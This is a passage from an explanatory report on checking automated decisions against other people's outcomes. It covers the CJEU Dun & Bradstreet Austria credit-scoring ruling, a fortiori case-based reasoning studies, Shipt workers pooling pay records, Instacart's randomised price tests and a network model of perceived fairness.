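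The plaintiffs object to two other changes. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The other stops companies from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which lenders have used to reach groups with less access to credit.

Lenders must also follow state law. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious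 decisions, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

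## The Vienna credit score case and other people's scores

US lenders have to give the real reasons for a refusal, but a refused applicant can rarely check whether they did. In a case from Vienna, an expert proposed checking a credit agency's explanation against the scores the agency had given other people. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on the case on 27 February 2025.

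The dispute concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, Article 22 protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect them significantly. If a company makes such a decision about someone, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### An explanation that contradicted the refusal

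In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told CK.

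D&B had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, which didn't fit what had happened to her, and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The court gave D&B two weeks to explain the logic or justify not doing so, but D&B sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had already explained enough, so CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

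That court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), thought D&B's information was very probably false. It reasoned that the right to information would be worthless if companies could lawfully invent their answers, so CK had to be able to check what D&B told her. Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must leave no doubt about what a company has to do, but the 2019 ruling required only "meaningful information". The court therefore asked a university professor to work out what D&B would have to disclose.

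### The expert's list of 100 people

The expert first listed what CK needed to know about her own score:

- the facts about her that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address or sex
- the mathematical formula
- the number that D&B had assigned to each fact
- the intervals within which different facts get the same number.

The intervals would show CK how close she was to a different result. If everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points, for example, a 39-year-old learns that her score may change on her next birthday. The formula had to produce CK's actual score when she put in her own numbers, and that score had to make the conclusion about her understandable.

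The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after. The list had to include at least 100 people, over a longer period if necessary. D&B would document all of these cases as fully as CK's, or at least 25 chosen by the court. It would have to justify in detail every score that differed from what the stated rule predicted. If the list cast doubt on the rule, an expert would get access to D&B's computer systems.

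CK's own data couldn't show whether the formula was genuine, because many formulas can fit one person's data. Suppose an agency tells Vera her score is 60 out of 100, where higher is better. She has lived at her address for five years and has no unpaid debts. The agency says it starts everyone at 50, adds 2 points for each year at the same address and subtracts 15 for each unpaid debt. That gives 60. But starting at 100 and subtracting 8 points for each year would also give 60, although that rule penalises people for staying where they are. The agency's list shows three other people, identified by codes.

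| Person | Years at address | Unpaid debts | Score by the stated rule | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| K1 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| K2 | 2 | 1 | 39 | 39 |
| K3 | 5 | 1 | 45 | 66 |

K1's score rules out the alternative formula, which would have given K1 20 points instead of 70. K3's score shows that the agency's own account is false too. K3 has an unpaid debt but otherwise matches Vera, and still scored 6 points higher. The agency may have used something it didn't mention, such as the district where K3 lives, or entered K3's data wrongly. In either case, the stated rule didn't produce K3's score from the data on the list.

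Vera can spot this without the formula if she knows that unpaid debts are supposed to count against people. With the formula, she can also recalculate every score, which catches errors that leave the order of the scores unchanged. If K3 had scored 55 instead of 66, the order would look right, but the score would still be 10 points too high.

The agency could try to invent a formula that fits everyone on the list. That is easy for two or three people but hard for 100, unless the formula is close to the real one. It also matters that the court chooses the cases, because the agency would prefer people whose scores fit its explanation. If 10 of the 100 scores did not fit the stated rule, a random selection of 25 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. If only two did not fit, the chance would be about 44 percent.

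An agency could also falsify the list. The expert wanted D&B to state who had ordered each score, who had received it and when, which would let someone check the list against the recipients' records. Even a perfect match would only show that the agency had described its rule truthfully, and a rule that marks people down for living in a poor district could still pass this test.

### Reasoning from precedents

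The comparison between Vera and K3 is an example of a fortiori reasoning, in which a conclusion that holds in one case must hold in any case where the grounds for it are at least as strong. Lawyers reason this way about precedents, and researchers have turned the idea into a test for data. van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, build on a theory that Horty proposed in 2011. Someone first decides, for each input, which values favour which outcome. A new case F is at least as strong as a past case G for an outcome s if

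G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every input d

where G(d) and F(d) are the two cases' values on input d, and ⪯ₛ means "favours s no more than". If G received outcome s, then F must receive it too.

The a fortiori test doesn't use distances, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. At the start of this report, that choice decided whether A or B was more similar to a refused applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, both in thousands. Under the a fortiori test, because the bank approved A, it must approve anyone who earns at least 41 and owes at most 14. The applicant earns slightly too little to qualify. Because the bank refused B, it must refuse anyone who earns at most 46 and owes at least 10.5, but the applicant owes slightly too little for this rule to apply. Neither precedent therefore settles the case. If the applicant had earned 41, the refusal would have contradicted A's approval.

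However, the test often gives no answer, because in most pairs of people each has some advantage over the other. It also assumes that each input always counts in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat other researchers' example that rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go. In lending, a second credit card might suggest experience with credit in someone with a high income, but financial strain in someone with a low one.

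### How often data break the constraint

A record is inconsistent if another record in the same data forces the opposite outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues measured the share of consistent records in several datasets. They used two statistical methods to decide whether each input counts for or against an outcome. One method considers each input alone, and the other considers all of them together.

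| Data | Records | Consistent, inputs judged alone | Consistent, inputs judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Phone and internet customers: stayed or left | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| University applicants: likely to get in or not | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Compas defendants: reoffended or not | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Compas, with age and previous offences only | 1,342 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
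| The same, with outcomes assigned by a simple rule | 907 | 100% | 100% |

The first three datasets appear to be largely synthetic, so the best evidence about real people comes from the Compas records, more than 90% of which are inconsistent. A few unusual people cause most of the conflicts. One is a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having no previous offences, a minor charge and no time in jail. She has the most favourable value on every input except age, so her case implies that everybody aged 49 or younger should have reoffended, but 2,296 of them did not.

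This doesn't mean that nine out of ten decisions about defendants were arbitrary, because the outcomes record what people did. Whether one person reoffends doesn't depend on whether a stranger with a shorter record did. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with those of a simple rule based on age and previous offences, every conflict disappeared. An agency that adds and subtracts points as it claims should also produce no conflicts. A conflict like the one between Vera and K3 is therefore strong evidence against the agency's account, while a conflict in data on who repaid their loans would be normal. None of these datasets contains a credit agency's scores, so they can't show how often agencies break their own stated rules.

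Another weakness is that a fortiori reasoning, though it avoids the choice of scale, still requires someone to decide whether each input counts for or against an outcome. For the phone and internet customers, changing how the computer decided this raised consistency from 59.2 to 95.6 percent, though the customers and their choices stayed the same. In a case like Vera's, the agency's explanation settles the question, because the agency has to state whether a debt counts for or against her.

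Precedents can also make a wrong decision look justified. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, by Prakken and Ratsma, describes a method that defends a computer's prediction by citing a past case, much as a lawyer would. An opponent can point out differences between the two cases or cite one with the opposite result, and the defender replies. The method suits yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals. It shows what one would have to assume to justify the prediction, not how the computer reached it.

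Prakken and Ratsma tested how often the method could find a precedent with no relevant difference for an opponent to attack. In data on about 7,000 phone and internet customers, it found one for 96.9 percent of correct predictions, but also for 93.5 percent of wrong ones. Large, inconsistent datasets contain a precedent for almost anything. The average customer had 77 equally good precedents, so the choice of which to show was somewhat arbitrary. A company that cites one supporting case therefore proves very little. The Vienna expert's test is harder to pass because it covers every case that breaks the rule, and the company doesn't choose the cases.

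### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result in their own case. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, briefly and in plain language, even if the system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The explanation is meant to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons.

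The word "actually" helps CK. If D&B gave the phone operator a different score for CK than the one it sent her, she is entitled to see the operator's version. D&B must also explain how it calculated that version and why the two scores differ.

Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because they aren't concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation that refers only to CK.

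The expert started with a formula because he or she wanted CK to be able to check the explanation, while the Court considered a formula insufficient because it mainly wanted her to understand the explanation. Suppose the agency tells Vera that she would have scored 66 if she had lived at her address for eight years. She understands this at once, but she can't tell whether it is true unless she can run the system herself or find somebody who has lived at one address for eight years and otherwise resembles her.

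### Who may see other people's scores

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien had foreseen that the expert's list would reveal data about the people on it. It asked whether D&B could show that data only to an authority or a court, an arrangement it called a "black box", and whether CK should then receive at least a pseudonymised version.

The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes the information it has to provide contains other people's personal data or trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A court may allow full or partial disclosure, as long as this goes no further than necessary. The need to protect others can't justify refusing the person all information.

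The ruling also affected an Austrian law that generally denied people access to their data if that access would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. According to the Vienna court, companies routinely cited trade secrets to justify giving people little or no information about their profiles.

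The Court did not grant CK a general right to see other people's scores for comparison. The procedure applies to information that a company already has to provide, and the Court never stated that this includes other people's scores. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the recipient to check its accuracy. The Court replied only that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. It neither approved nor rejected the list of 100 people. The datenschutz notizen blog post *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* describes the right to information as comprehensive. That seems fair for information about the agency's own method, but not for information about how it treated other customers.

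If a national court asks for such a list, the black box lets judges compare CK with 100 people without her learning anyone's debts. But CK then can't see the evidence or challenge it, and the Vienna court doubted whether this was compatible with her right to an effective remedy, except within narrow limits.

Pseudonyms would solve only part of the problem, because the expert's examples of inputs included date of birth and address, which are enough to identify most people even without a name. Removing or blurring these details would protect the people on the list, but then nobody could check how the formula treats age or address. The Vienna court therefore described the comparison cases as "not anonymised". As a compromise, an expert could recalculate the scores in private and tell CK only how many fitted the stated rule. She might learn, for example, that 24 of 25 matched, and what the company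 said about the other one. This would require her to trust the expert instead of the company.

### Austria after the ruling

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association representing credit agencies to draw attention to the right to information about credit scoring. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had suspended at least one similar complaint against a credit agency until the Court of Justice decided CK's case.

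A later Austrian decision, published in redacted form by the privacy campaign group noyb (2025), concerned a score called the RiskIndicator. It held that a company had infringed a man's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision by calculating the score automatically and passing it on. The company had also failed to tell him about the automated decision-making, to explain its logic and likely effects, and to answer his request for information properly. He therefore won on whether the company was allowed to decide about him in this way, which explanations alone don't address.

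Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand an explanation. Its ruling of 11 June 2026 concerned a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Customers with poor scores could automatically lose the option of paying by invoice or in instalments. The Federal Administrative Court had found in November 2025 that this was enough to entitle him to an explanation from the credit agency, because the score was a decisive factor in how the company treated its customers.

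The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It accepted that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it largely determines what a shop or phone company does, even though that company has the last word. The Court of Justice had ruled this in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. But the lower court hadn't established that the shop had made any particular decision about this man, or how it had affected him. The mere possibility of a score harming someone is not enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already taken this view in December 2025 and called its case law on the requirement settled.

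There is a reasonable argument for this limit, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the automated decisions covered by Article 22, which must have a legal or similarly significant effect. But it puts people in a difficult position when a company doesn't tell them what it decided, as when an online shop doesn't display the option to pay by invoice. A customer who suspects a score was the reason may need the agency's information to confirm it, but has no right to an explanation of the score until someone establishes that there was a decision.

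CK doesn't have this problem, because the phone operator refused her and gave the credit assessment as its reason. The Court of Justice left it to the Vienna court to decide exactly what D&B must disclose to her, and the Vienna court doesn't appear to have published a decision on this.

The limit also makes comparators harder to find. Suppose Vera finds K3, who got a phone contract without difficulty and is willing to help. K3 can ask the agency for a copy of their own data, including the score. But the agency doesn't have to explain how it calculated the score unless the score led to a decision that significantly affected K3.

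## Shoppers and delivery workers who compared their own records

People can sometimes find others to compare themselves with without a company's help. In two American cases, delivery workers and grocery shoppers took screenshots of what an app had paid or charged them and pooled the results. All of them had agreed to take part, unlike the people whose scores the Vienna expert wanted D&B to list.

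### Pay records from Shipt workers

Shipt, a grocery delivery company that Target bought in 2017, used to pay workers $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the value of the goods, so they could check their own pay. In spring 2020, it started testing a new formula that it didn't publish. Shipt claimed the new system was fairer because it considered things like mileage and shopping time, but many workers thought they were earning less.

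*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how organisers first collected screenshots of their fellow workers' pay histories and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. Calacci then built the Shipt Calculator with them and the non-profit Coworker.org. This program received screenshots by text message and read the numbers automatically.

The program calculated what each order would have paid under the old formula. For example, one worker received $14.00 for delivering goods worth $187.55. The old formula would have paid $5 + 0.075 × $187.55 = $19.07, which is $5.07 more. Because both payments are for the same order, a change in the size of people's orders can't explain the difference.

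This counterfactual changes the company's rule instead of the worker's inputs, and a worker could have calculated it alone. The pool added information about other people by telling a worker who texted "METRO" the average pay per order and per week in their area, if at least ten other workers there had signed up.

By October 2020, 201 workers had sent in 5,684 orders. The program sometimes misread numbers, such as reading $16 as $6, which would look like a pay cut. The researchers therefore dropped orders whose figures didn't add up, along with very large orders and workers who had sent in fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

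Average pay per order was $0.57 higher than it would have been under the old formula, but about 41 percent of the workers earned less, and half of those lost at least 10 percent. Almost a third earned more, which suggests that pay hardly changed for the rest. The workers who lost money tended to lose it every week. The researchers couldn't find out why, because the only other thing they knew about them was where they worked, which didn't explain the losses.

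In two earlier counts, the share of workers who lost pay was also 41 percent. The MIT Media Lab counted 94 workers, and Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* covered 213. The counts come from the same growing collection of records, so they don't independently confirm one another.

In *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, Noor quotes Shipt as saying that average base pay had remained consistent. The pooled data don't really contradict this. They show that an average can hold steady or even rise while two in five workers lose money, which no worker could have seen from their own payslips.

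### The same groceries at different prices

The second case involved Instacart, an app that sells groceries from many supermarket chains. In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union tested whether the app showed everyone the same prices.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different Target or Safeway store. Volunteers, most of them on a video call, put the same 18 to 20 items in their online carts at the same time and took screenshots, without buying anything. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 had records complete enough to use.

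| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Items shown at more than one price | 74% |
| Average gap between the lowest and highest price of those items | 13% |
| Largest gap | 23% |
| Average difference in basket totals | About 7% |

At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. A basket from a Safeway in Seattle came to $114.34 for 8 percent of the volunteers, while others saw totals of $119.85 or $123.93.

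Groundwork Collaborative estimated that these price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7 percent of what Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. Instacart called the estimate completely wrong because it extrapolates from short tests to a whole year. The objection is fair, because 7 percent is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, judging by the published totals. A household would lose $1,200 only if it always paid the highest prices and would otherwise have always paid the lowest.

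### When chance sets the price

Instacart didn't dispute that prices had differed. It said it had randomly assigned customers to groups, by product category and store, to help retailers learn how price changes affect sales. It denied using personal, demographic or behavioural information about individuals to set prices.

If that is right, no fact about a shopper explains the price they saw. Suppose Gwen sees eggs at $4.79 while Ivo sees them at $3.99. A list of the factors behind Gwen's price would include nothing about her, and a counterfactual couldn't tell her what to change. Instacart could have told her that she was in a price test, but it assured retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". She could discover the difference only by comparing her price with someone else's.

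Such a test satisfies individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues define it, because everyone has the same chance of getting each price. But in a survey reported by James (2026) in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, 72 percent of recent Instacart users didn't want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

The volunteers' data fit Instacart's account but don't prove it. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, though they didn't ask the Safeway shoppers about past use. With about 40 people per store, they could have missed a modest effect, and they couldn't test for characteristics they hadn't asked about. As with the Apple Card couples, two people can't tell why their results differ just by comparing them.

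At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. If Instacart had chosen separately among three price levels for each of five product categories, there would have been 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, and most of 40 shoppers would have had one to themselves. So one random draw, or very few, seems to have set most of a shopper's prices, which would explain why high and low prices didn't cancel out across a basket.

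### What Instacart and regulators changed

The findings came out on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests, so that people shopping at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. They and food brands can also still test different discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, so two shoppers may still pay different amounts for the same eggs.

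Most of the legal response has focused on personal data, which Instacart says its tests didn't use. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to disclose when they use such data to set prices. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a similar policy. Fortune (2026) reports that the FTC defines personalised pricing as using personal data to estimate how much someone is willing to spend. The FTC's chairman argued that people expect a listed price "to be the same price that everyone else sees". Random price tests also show people different prices, but the FTC's definition doesn't cover them.

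Companies covered by the policy would have to disclose the basis for a personalised price and the types of data used to set it, according to FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026). The quoted wording doesn't require them to show what anyone else paid.

In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, DoorDash and Target, to explain how they set prices. The ride and delivery companies among them must also explain how they calculate workers' pay. As James notes, the orders are part of a study and don't mean that any company broke the law. The companies have 45 days to respond, and the FTC hasn't announced when it will publish its findings. DoorDash plans to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

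### What volunteers' records can't show

Neither group of volunteers was a random sample. Two shoppers are enough to show that Instacart charged different prices, but a non-random sample could give a wrong estimate of how many people paid extra. If Instacart assigned prices at random, which outsiders can't check, the volunteers saw a fair sample of prices even though they weren't a fair sample of customers.

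The Shipt study had no such protection against bias. Workers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to send in their records, and the analysis covered 140 of about 200,000 workers. The study is good evidence that the new formula cut some workers' pay, but the figure for all workers may be far from 41 percent.

Pooling records also leaves the company's inputs hidden. Shipt workers could measure their losses because they knew the old formula, but they couldn't work out the new one. Consumer Reports faced a harder version of this problem in spring 2026, when 174 volunteers compared fares on Uber and Lyft. Its *Different Prices for the Same Ride* reports a median gap of 42.4 percent between the lowest and highest groups of fares on the same route. Uber objected that a screenshot records the time only to the minute, while fares can change within seconds. This objection applies less to the grocery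 test, because Instacart says its test prices didn't fluctuate from minute to minute.

People who agree to share their data still face privacy risks. Calacci and Pentland point out that pay records could reveal the entire income of workers with no other job. In the fares test, Uber told Consumer Reports that it had used the anonymised data to re-identify volunteers and had found three errors. Correcting them made the results more accurate and reduced the median gap from 49.8 to 42.4 percent. But the volunteers may not have expected Uber to work out who they were, and they had no way to check Uber's records in turn.

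### How visible peers affect a sense of fairness

Pooling also changes whom people compare themselves with. Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, models people as points in a network, with a link between any two who can see each other's results. Person i feels fairly treated if

(1/n) Σ h(j) ≤ h(i)

Here h(i) is i's own outcome, where higher numbers are better, and the sum runs over the n people i can see. In other words, people feel fairly treated if they do at least as well as the average of their visible peers.

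In a hypothetical example, two cities have four delivery workers each. A new formula raises the pay of two workers in each city (h = 1) and cuts the pay of the other two (h = 0). The four whose pay rose feel fairly treated, because nobody they know can have done better. Whether the other four feel fairly treated depends on whom they know.

| Worker with a pay cut | City | Visible colleagues | Average outcome of those colleagues | Feels fairly treated |
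|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | North | Bo (rise), Dev (cut) | 0.5 | No |
| Dev | North | Cleo (cut) | 0 | Yes |
| Gus | South | Eli (rise) | 1 | No |
| Hal | South | Fay (rise) | 1 | No |

Three of the four workers in North feel fairly treated, compared with two of the four in South, although the formula gave both cities the same results. Dev feels fairly treated only because the one colleague he knows also had a pay cut. If Cleo tells him about Bo's pay rise, he will feel unfairly treated too, and the difference between the cities will disappear. An area average like the one from the Shipt Calculator could have the same effect.

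Charpentier shows that if two groups get good outcomes equally often, the difference in how fairly they feel treated disappears once everyone can see the whole network. But in this example, everyone whose pay was cut then feels unfairly treated. The model compares only outcomes, so it doesn't account for whether Dev's pay fell for a good reason, such as his orders requiring less driving.

People with many connections also appear in more comparisons. If d is the number of links a person has, then across all the comparisons in a network,

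average visible outcome − true average outcome = Cov(d, h) / average d

The covariance, Cov(d, h), is positive when better-connected people tend to have better outcomes. Suppose Bo and Eli each also know Ada, the eighth worker, who got a rise, and Eli knows Fay. The network then has seven links, and two people see each other through each link, which makes 14 views. Nine of these are of someone with a rise, so rises make up 64 percent of what people see but only 50 percent of the results. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If Shipt workers with pay cuts posted most in the forums where organisers recruited, readers would have seen a larger share of cuts than the formula produced.

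Charpentier also argues that differences in perceived fairness grow when people mostly know members of their own group, even if the groups get equal results. The support for this is weaker. Charpentier acknowledges in a remark that the main effect disappears when the groups' average outcomes are equal, leaving only smaller effects or those that depend on who has more connections. The simulation doesn't settle the matter, because its formula gives one group outcomes about 0.23 higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, before connections have any effect.
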